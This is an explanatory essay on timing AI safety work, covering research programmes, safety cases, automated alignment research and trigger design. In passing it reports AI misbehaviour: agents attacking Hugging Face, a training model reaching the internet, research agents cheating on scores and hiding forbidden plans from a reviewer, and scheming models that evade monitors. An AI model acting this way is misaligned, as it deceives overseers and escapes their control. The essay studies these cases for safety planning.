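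Ord's main example of a slow project that succeeded is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. He founded it with William MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact of his own donations. Most new organisations don't grow like that, so the example shows how much a slow project can achieve but is little evidence of how often that happens.

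He also argues that the world would be very different if transformative AI arrived late. If it came in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as now. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections. A burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry or invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest chip supplier. Double-digit unemployment might make voters demand regulation that no legislature would pass today.

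Ord concludes that people should be less keen on plans that closely fit present conditions, and more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. He advises against giving up principles to please whoever currently runs a government or an AI company. But the unpredictability of future conditions also makes it hard to design anything specific for 2035. That is a reason to favour general resources such as skills, money and trusted institutions, as he said in 2014.

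He thinks the world as a whole prepares too little for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may neglect late arrival. One reader replied that the specialists aren't well prepared for early arrival either. Much of their research on problems other than alignment assumes plenty of time, and almost none of it addresses how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

### The case for early-arrival work

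Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a comment on Ord's essay that most people should focus on early arrival. An earlier section quoted his estimate of a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. Besides neglect, he gave three reasons why early arrival offers more leverage. People can aim their work better at a world that has changed less, the danger is greater, and thinking about near, concrete events probably helps them avoid mistakes.

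Greenblatt also expects work for early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work for late arrival would help less if AI comes early. The first claim is plausible for people and organisations, since a team that tests models in 2027 can still test models in 2035, but less so for methods designed around today's models, which a new kind of AI could make obsolete. Another reader doubted that work for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies use the same belief in early arrival to justify racing ahead.

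Ord largely accepts the point about leverage. In his interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. He still rejects the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce benefits within a year or two.

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future then goes well. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research note behind the previous section's three scenarios, two of the researchers estimated the value of a future without a takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value, 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. They thought 2027 carried more risk of a few people seizing power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more control.

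On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly reduce the risk by that much more in 2027, so they should favour the early date. Funders should aim nearer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly and might later pay for large amounts of AI labour. Forethought tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, aim towards 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

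The researchers call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The distinction between kinds of work seems more reliable than the percentages. Greenblatt, who disagrees with much of the case for late arrival, also says the counterargument he finds most sympathetic is the one about work on improving the future.

Leverage leaves out how likely each arrival date is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point if transformative AI arrives in 2027 or by half a point if it arrives in 2035, and that success in 2035 is worth 1.4 times as much. Leverage is then 1 for 2027 and 0.7 for 2035. But if arrival in 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for it has the higher expected value, by 1.4 to 1.

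### Actions that suit any date

Some people think attention to dates is a distraction. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argues that anyone whose plan changes with every new forecast should find a sturdier plan. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and then spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. They had ignored what the original project would achieve along the way.

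The example with X and Y supports her view of small revisions. With equal leverage, Y beats X under both forecasts, even though the chance of arrival within two years is 10% in one and 50% in the other. So a new model that moved that chance by three points would be no reason to reconsider the choice between them.

Larger differences in the expected arrival date do matter. The commenter tlevin listed questions that depend on the date, including when philanthropists should spend, whether to go to graduate school, and whether the current American administration will make the crucial choices. Another commenter pointed out that someone who expects transformative AI by January 2029 has more reason to specialise in influencing Republicans. Benjamin Todd agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans monthly. He estimated that investing in skills, organisations or movements could give someone about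 ten times as much leverage in the 2030s. If leverage would otherwise be the same at every date, a tenfold gain would outweigh the risk of being too late as long as that risk was below 90%.

Elmore presents a pause as a policy that makes sense whenever transformative AI arrives, though she accepts that dates matter more for planning a career than for choosing a policy. She may be right about the policy, but campaigning for it takes time. A campaign that needs five years to win over a legislature could succeed too late. One reply noted that campaigners must also decide how quickly to use up their people and money.

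### A ten-year plan after November 2026

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made revisions large enough to matter, bringing their forecast for automated AI research forward to 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Suppose a planner raises their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within two years from 5% to 35%, and within ten years from 45% to 75%. (These numbers are invented.) A two-year project then keeps 65% of its full value instead of 95%, and a ten-year project keeps 25% instead of 55%. To be worth choosing, the ten-year project now needs 2.6 times the yield of the two-year one, up from about 1.7 times. That rules out many slow projects but not the exceptional ones Ord has in mind. A planner who expects several years to pass between automated research and transformative AI should revise these estimates by less.

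A ten-year plan must also pass Mowshowitz's two tests. It shouldn't need more time than we may have if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and it shouldn't fail if it doesn't arrive that year. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows development.

Applying the first test to each project separately would rule out all slow work, including projects with a large payoff in the 2030s. It makes more sense to apply it to all of a planner's projects together. Even then the test is hard to pass, because Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He sees this as a reason to gain more time.

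A ten-year programme to train alignment researchers, for example, would fail the first test if nobody in it did useful work before 2031. To pass, it could place its first recruits with existing teams during 2027 and publish whatever they find. It would fail the second test if it spent its whole budget that year, or if it told its supporters that 2027 was certain to be decisive.

The second test deserves as much attention as the first. Naam's evidence that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks is one good reason to expect a quieter 2027 than the revised forecasts imply. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if people did too much confident work on early arrival and the danger didn't appear on schedule, that work could look silly and make it harder to get attention for late arrival. Even when a small probability was well judged, people tend to think it was zero once the event hasn't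 happened.

### Building a portfolio

Like Ord, Cotton-Barratt preferred separate efforts for early and late arrival to a single strategy that tries to handle both.

If returns are logarithmic, planners should divide resources between early and late arrival in proportion to probability times leverage. Leverage here excludes neglect, which the rule already accounts for. For example, if early arrival has a 25% chance and double leverage, and late arrival has a 75% chance and normal leverage, their weights are 0.5 and 0.75, so early arrival should get 40% of the resources.

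Now suppose today's budget is €100 million and other funders will later add €100 million for late arrival. The best split of the combined €200 million is still 40% for early arrival and 60% for late arrival, or €80 million and €120 million. Today's funders should therefore spend €80 million on early arrival and €20 million on late arrival. If the later money will come only because somebody builds a field now, today's funders should spend more on building it.

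### A funder, a ministry and a doctoral student

A funder with €100 million could spend 30% of its remaining money each year, close to Cook and Corlouer's rates for AGI around 2030. Ignoring investment returns, it would have €34 million left after three years. If it spent 12% a year instead, which is nearer their rates for AGI around 2040, it would have €68 million left. A rate of about 20% would leave about half the money and seems a reasonable compromise for a funder that takes both dates seriously.

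Forethought's warning is a reason to limit how fast the funder spends. If AI arrives soon, there may be too few skilled people to use the money, so quick grants should go mainly to existing teams. The 20% rate applies to funders as a group, so if the others are all paying for work aimed at AI arriving in 2027, a single fund may do more good by supporting a slow project that nobody else will fund.

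**A ministry** has less freedom to specialise in early or late arrival, because no other body in the country can do its job. Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient arrival date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before. The ministry can decide within months who would take charge in an AI emergency, which would be useful even if transformative AI arrived in 2027.

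A ministry should also consider slow projects. Ord told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10% within one year and 60% within ten. A one-year measure then has a 90% chance of being finished in time and a ten-year project has a 40% chance, so the project has to be worth 2.25 times as much when finished to justify the same money. A European alternative might well be worth that much, but a ministry that funds it still needs the emergency plan.

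A doctoral student with four years left could leave now for a job in AI safety. In this invented example, the job produces 1 unit of useful work a year, while staying produces 0.3 a year until graduation and 2 a year afterwards. Staying produces more in total if transformative AI arrives more than about seven years from now. If the student gives a 40% chance to arrival in three years and a 60% chance to arrival in 12, the expected total is 10.7 for staying and 8.4 for leaving. If work counts three times as much when AI arrives early, staying is still better, by 11.4 to 10.8. With the same weighting but even odds, leaving is better, by 10.5 to about 10.

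The result is close, so the student's circumstances should decide it. Someone who could join a strong team next month has more reason to leave than someone who would spend a year looking for a job. Elmore, who did her own organising while at Harvard, thinks people are too quick to rule out a doctorate, given that a student already has some authority and a flexible schedule. If she is right, 0.3 a year is too low for some students.

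An unfinished thesis might also be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research to future AI systems, so that the systems depend less on their own judgement about what to study. This works only if the systems are trustworthy enough to continue the research and there is still time to use the results. A student who stays can make this more likely to work by writing up the problem and the failed attempts as they go, instead of waiting until the final year.

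## Turning alignment theories into plans with dates

Theoretical alignment work is among the slowest ways to prepare for transformative AI, and much of it has no completion date. A funder can't compare it with faster projects until somebody works out what it would deliver, how long that would take and what has to be true for it to work.

### From a theory to a schedule

Suppose, as an invented example, that a research group thinks a model's internal activity shows a recognisable pattern whenever the model states something it believes to be false. The group could turn this theory into a plan in five steps:

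1. State what the theory would guarantee, and for which systems. Here it might be a 99% chance of catching any deliberate falsehood from a model built with today's methods.
2. Name the artefact that delivers the guarantee, meaning something a developer can use. It could be a training method, a test, a mathematical proof or a safety case. Here it is a test.
3. List the untested assumptions and the outside help the work depends on. The pattern might vanish in more capable models, and only AI companies can give the group access to the internals of the best ones.
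4. Estimate the lead times. Two years of research, one of validation and six months for companies to adopt the test make three and a half years.
5. Name a fallback in case AI arrives first, such as closer monitoring of what models do.

The second step is easy to skip. If a group sets a goal like "understand deception", nobody can tell when the group has finished, so nobody can tell whether it is behind schedule.

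The safety case is probably the least familiar of the four artefacts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case usually depends on the other artefacts for evidence, such as a test result or a proof.

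### The chance of finishing in time

With these estimates, a planner can work out the chance that the research will be ready when AI arrives. Suppose that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in the first of three successive periods, and a 30% chance in each of the other two. The work has a 5% chance of being ready for the first period, 35% for the second and 70% for the third. (All these numbers are invented.) The total is then:

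0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.335

So the research has about a 34% chance of succeeding in time, less than half the 70% that the group might quote if asked whether it would succeed. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Ready for the third period with 80% probability | 36.5% |
| Ready for the second period with 45% probability | 36.5% |
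| Ready for the first period with 15% probability | 37.5% |
| Certain to be ready for the third period | 42.5% |
| Whole schedule one period earlier (35%, 70%, 70%) | 56.0% |

A ten-point improvement is worth most in the first period, because AI is most likely to arrive then. But moving the whole research schedule one period earlier gives by far the largest gain. Delaying AI by one period would have the same effect if the research continued in the meantime. Making the research certain to succeed in the end adds only nine points, because it helps only if AI comes late.

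The readiness figures may also be too high. Suppose the work is ready by the third period only if the theory is true, the group finishes, and companies use the result. If these conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of nearly 89% for the overall probability to be 70%. If each has a probability of 80%, the probability that the work is ready is only 51%, and the total falls from 34% to 28%.

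### Two plans that ended early

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, began to focus on what it called agent foundations, mathematical research into how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and keep its goals. One of its best-known papers, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The research aimed at understanding, and it was never clear what concrete output would be used to apply that understanding to a real AI system.

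MIRI (2024) recounts that it moved its main focus to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, then made policy and communications its top priority. Later in 2024 it closed its agent foundations team, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) after losing his job there. By December, MIRI still supported some alignment research but thought the field had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI.

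MIRI gave up its mathematical research because it expected the results to come too late, which does not show that the mathematics was wrong. Its fallback was to persuade governments, which is also slow, and it made that its priority about 11 years after the research began. If MIRI had named a fallback in 2013 and set a date for switching to it, the campaign could have started much earlier.

Unlike agent foundations, OpenAI's Superalignment team had a deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised the work 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI would then run at a huge scale to do the rest. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) adds that this researcher must be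 trustworthy, which is probably the harder part.

To meet this goal, the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. To succeed, it had to convince other machine learning and safety researchers with its evidence. The fallback was thin. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that, if the team failed, it hoped the findings would help everyone "plan appropriately".

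The team lasted less than a year. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, 20% of its 2023 computing power would have become a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more.

The four years would have ended in July 2027, so nobody found out whether they were enough. A planner estimating lead times for research inside a company should therefore treat the company's continued support as a dependency and estimate its probability separately.

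### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on what it calls heuristic explanations. The usual way to learn how often a model does something is to run it many times and count. This works badly for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, 100,000 test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it. Testing also can't show what a model will do in circumstances the testers can't create.

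ARC wants to estimate such things by analysing how the network computes its answers. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current target is a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC describes its present work as trying to outperform random sampling, which gives it a clear intermediate test. It eventually wants to produce a training method. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's founder Paul Christiano explains that developers would use explanations of a model's behaviour in training to predict how it will behave elsewhere, then use those predictions to train it better.

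Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. His plan rests on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, even if the result looks surprising at first. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found such explanations eventually. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. A training process discovers complicated behaviour automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar search could discover the explanation.

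He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Like the 34% above, this figure already accounts for both the difficulty of the problem and the risk of finishing late. Counting some smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He knows of very few other projects that offer as much.

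A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the explanations would catch the behaviour that matters most. A scheming model, one that behaves well only until it can safely stop, performs just as well in training as an honest one. An explanation of why the model performs well could therefore leave out the scheming. The critic couldn't see how the method would explain the scheming while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance either. In a 2026 reply, someone at ARC claimed to have much clearer answers than a year earlier, but wasn't sure the critic would find them comforting.

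ARC says it no longer pursues most of the approaches in its first major report, which was about getting models to reveal what they know. It rejects any method that it can imagine plausibly failing. This lets it discard bad ideas without testing them, but it may also discard some that would have worked on real models.

### A programme that AI overtook

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and is due to end it in late 2027. Under the original plan, a powerful AI would submit its work, such as a controller for a power grid, with a mathematical proof that the work met a safety specification, rather than act directly in the world. A "gatekeeper" would release only work whose proof had passed an automatic check. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

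The plan included £18 million to train specialised AI systems to write the proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped that part shortly before applications closed, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives his reasons. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had been about to pay for. Had he gone ahead, he would probably have funded none of the applicants.

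According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the same progress also disproved one of the plan's assumptions, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped a second round of trials in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

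Faster AI shortened one of the programme's lead times to almost nothing, but it probably also removed the agreement its original guarantee depended on. A schedule that listed only the technical work would have looked better after the surprise. The third step of the procedure would have shown the problem, because it also covers what other people have to do.

The programme is still active. ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for checking proofs, and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use. It planned to decide on another round of applications by 30 November 2026. The new guarantee is narrower, though. A provably secure firewall might stop a misaligned AI from breaking into a water system, but it wouldn't make the AI any less misaligned. Ammann also points out that once machines check the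 proofs, people mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which somebody still has to get right.

### Debate and safety cases

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested it in 2018. Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton in 2025.

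The sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. To argue that the system won't sabotage the research, a developer would have to support four specific claims that researchers can test: training has made the system good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the system will stay honest once it is in use, and the work can tolerate an occasional dishonest answer.

The second claim needs new theory. A dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. In 2025, researchers including Irving proposed a version of debate that avoids this problem under certain assumptions, but nobody had shown that those assumptions hold for real models. The Institute therefore produced a template for a safety case and a list of open problems, with no completion date.

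OpenAI took up safety cases in more urgent circumstances. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it put its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. In September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

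The September guidelines did not require a safety case before a run could continue. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, though OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself. In December its leaders proposed common standards under which any company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce this.

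A safety case for a training run has to argue that the model can't do serious harm during training. It can't assume that the model is already aligned, because training is supposed to align it. OpenAI's argument depends on cutting the training systems off from the internet, monitoring what models do and stopping them quickly. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

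On 20 September, a mistake in the network settings gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a system that can halt research models within 35 seconds. A safety case written a week earlier might well have listed network isolation among its evidence. This is a reason to write safety cases, since explicit assumptions are easier to check, but also a reason never to let a whole case depend on one safeguard.

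### Safeguards for any date

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan their research around the possibility that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, which they consider plausible. They think some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but that it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They therefore want their safety measures to be "anytime", meaning that the company could put them in place quickly whenever it needed them. In practice, this favours measures that fit into how companies already train models.

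The first of two lines of defence is to train the model well, with AI helping people judge its answers. The second, in case the training has failed, is to limit what the model can reach and watch what it does, as an employer might with an employee who could be disloyal.

The approach depends on what Shah and colleagues call continuity, the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do. They accept that progress could still become very fast. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and find flaws before the next. The approach doesn't have to work for arbitrarily powerful AI, and Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence for later.

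Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that quick safeguards would work with 50% probability in each of the first two periods and 40% in the third, because they weaken as models improve. Their total probability of working is 47%, compared with 34% for the theory. If the safeguards and the theory fail independently, using both raises the total to 66%. Nearly all of the 19 points that the theory adds come from the second and third periods, so a slow theory is still useful as a backup for quick safeguards.

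Many pairs of methods are unlikely to fail independently. Christiano thinks that most current research falls into a few families, and that the methods within each are likely to fail together. For example, people may become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, which would defeat most kinds of monitoring at once. He argues for ARC's research on the grounds that its method would not depend on people recognising such behaviour.

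### Letting AI do the research

Several projects in 2026 revived the central idea of Superalignment on a smaller scale. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces specific safety failures through further training, with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied the idea to research on supervising AI smarter than people.

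Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader. It gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results and trying one method after another. In each attempt, the agents trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip.

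Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They averaged this share over three to five benchmarks in a way that penalised neglecting any of them. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark for each problem and used Petri, an audit in which an AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and then judges the response.

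The agents found methods that improved all ten target behaviours. The gains carried over to the benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always showed up in the audits. Twenty-eight researchers with experience of the relevant problems submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

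The contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how well that method performs. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest having people build the benchmarks, AI search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Surprisingly, starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

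The check for side effects was also fairly loose. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Another experiment bears more directly on aligning AI that is more capable than its supervisor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it produced a model that scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Petri was both the target Sonnet worked toward and the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to the audit. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

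The models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks of progress. The experiment gives little idea of what would happen with a gap of several years, or with a model that was trying to hide its failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

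A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to hide from the reviewer that their plan was forbidden. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

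The study's largest limitation is that every problem in it already had a benchmark. Without one, an agent has no score to improve. Some dangerous failures may appear only in more capable models or during days of independent work, and each attempt to fix those failures could take days instead of half an hour. Capabilities are easier to score, so alignment research could speed up a great deal and still fall behind capabilities research.

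### Can theory arrive in time?

Some people think alignment may not need a new theory because incremental methods will suffice. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is a fair example of how that could work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access without needing a new theory.

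But the failures came to light only once people were using the model. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed the misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents. It has added tests for that behaviour but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour in advance. Learning from failures after release is fine as long as people can recover from the first serious one. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks there is a very good chance that the methods remain sound but developers apply them badly.

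Another answer is that AI can do the remaining research. ARIA's cancelled grants offer some support for this, because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to learn the skills he had planned to pay specialists to develop. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. The August study is the best evidence so far, but it covers the part of alignment research that is easiest to score. ARC's search for explanations and the proofs behind debate are much harder to score, although a computer can check a formal proof.

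The work that AI can't speed up will limit how soon a theory is finished. Suppose a theory needs four more years of work, and after the first year AI makes research four times as fast. The remaining three years of work then take nine months, for a total of a year and nine months. If one of those three years goes to judgements that only people can make, the total is two and a half years. Christiano worries about this kind of bottleneck because he thinks AI's conceptual work could remain "slop" that only looks good, at a time when people are too busy with emergencies to check it.

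MIRI argues that the world needs more time. In the calculation, one extra period raised the chance of success from 34% to 56%. Christiano agrees that more time would help, but expects it to amount to months or years rather than decades, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. The 56% also assumes that research continues at full speed during the delay, and both MIRI and OpenAI have closed teams that might have done some of it.

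None of the five programmes has yet delivered the guarantee it set out to. They are a small sample of famous programmes, and two are only a few years old, but their record is a good reason not to rely entirely on a theory being ready by a particular date. The quick safeguards should come first, because only they have much chance of being ready if transformative AI arrives in the next year or two. Funding a few slower theories that would fail for different reasons still seems worthwhile, especially if their backers can find out early that the theories are wrong. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to 12 months.

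## Setting triggers for changing course

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that will prompt a specified change of plan. For example, a funder backing a slow research programme can decide at the start which observations would lead it to stop paying. Without a trigger, the funder has to make that decision after years of investment, when it is hard to make well, and will make it late if it waits for proof. Triggers also let a government or an AI company start with modest precautions and tighten them as evidence comes in, without first settling when transformative AI will arrive.

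### Assumptions, pathways and commitments

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. A planner lists what must stay true for an existing plan to work, then picks out the assumptions that could plausibly fail while the plan is running and would make it fail if they did. For each one, the planner chooses a signpost, an event or measurement that would show the assumption failing. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it doesn't.

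ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, for example, assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The first open release of a model able to break into well-defended computer systems could have been a signpost. Lobbying against such releases would have been a shaping action, and paying for defensive software, which ARIA turned to later, would have been a hedge.

Planners who watch a signpost also need to know how early to start the replacement plan. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for problems such as flood protection. Planners find the point at which a policy stops meeting its objective, then work backwards to when its replacement has to start. Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a storm barrier takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by a centimetre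 a year, the town has to start building when the rise reaches 30 centimetres, and it doesn't need to know in advance which year that will be.

An AI company could plan its supervision of AI agents in the same way. Suppose its engineers can review 1,000 changes to its software a day, the agents now make 250, and their output doubles every four months. Human review will stop working in eight months. If an automated monitor takes six months to build, the company must start within two months, when the agents will be making about 350 changes a day. (All the numbers in both examples are invented.)

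AI developers set triggers through if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay training or release if they aren't. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives three examples: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

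### The parts of a usable trigger

A trigger is easy to ignore if its wording leaves room for argument. The table lists what a trigger needs to specify, with an invented example for a company whose AI agents do research.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What somebody will observe | Share of agent sessions that include an attempt to get round a restriction |
| Threshold | The level that counts, and how to treat uncertainty | One in 10,000, at the upper end of the 95% interval |
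| Observer | Who takes the measurement | An outside evaluator with access to the logs |
| Deadline | How long the observer and the company have | Two weeks for the result, two days for the action |
| Action | What changes | Agents lose internet access |
| Override | Who can cancel the action, and how | The board, in writing, with its reasons published within a month |

Whether a trigger fires can depend on how its rule handles uncertainty. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold of 2 is met if the rule uses the top of the interval but not if it uses the bottom. Which end to use depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose acting does 1 unit of harm whether or not the danger is real, and failing to act on a real danger does 20. Acting is then worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 5%, long before anyone could prove the danger is real.

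Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. He also warns that measurement will dwindle to occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding it. He expects companies to resist precise triggers, because ambiguity leaves managers free to decide and helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Letting managers override a trigger restores some of that freedom, but the trigger commits them to very little if they can override it quietly.

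Finding a good measure is probably the hardest part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes three that companies could publish, any of which could be used in a trigger: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

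### How early a trigger must fire

AI keeps improving while somebody measures it and while somebody responds. If a measure of danger doubles every *D* months, measuring takes *m* months and responding takes *r* months, the trigger has to be at:

trigger level = danger level / 2^((*m* + *r*)/*D*)

If a hypothetical measure doubles every four months, and a company takes 2.5 months to measure it and six months to respond, the measure will double 2.125 times in those 8.5 months, growing by a factor of about 4.4. The trigger must therefore be about 4.4 times lower than the danger level. If the danger level is 100, the company has to act on a reading of about 23, which may look quite harmless.

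| Change to the example | Total lag | Factor below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 4.4 |
| Responding takes three months | 5.5 months | 2.6 |
| Measuring takes two weeks | 6.5 months | 3.1 |
| A new measurement starts only every three months | Up to 11.5 months | 7.3 |
| Danger doubles every three months | 8.5 months | 7.1 |
| Danger doubles every two months | 8.5 months | 19 |

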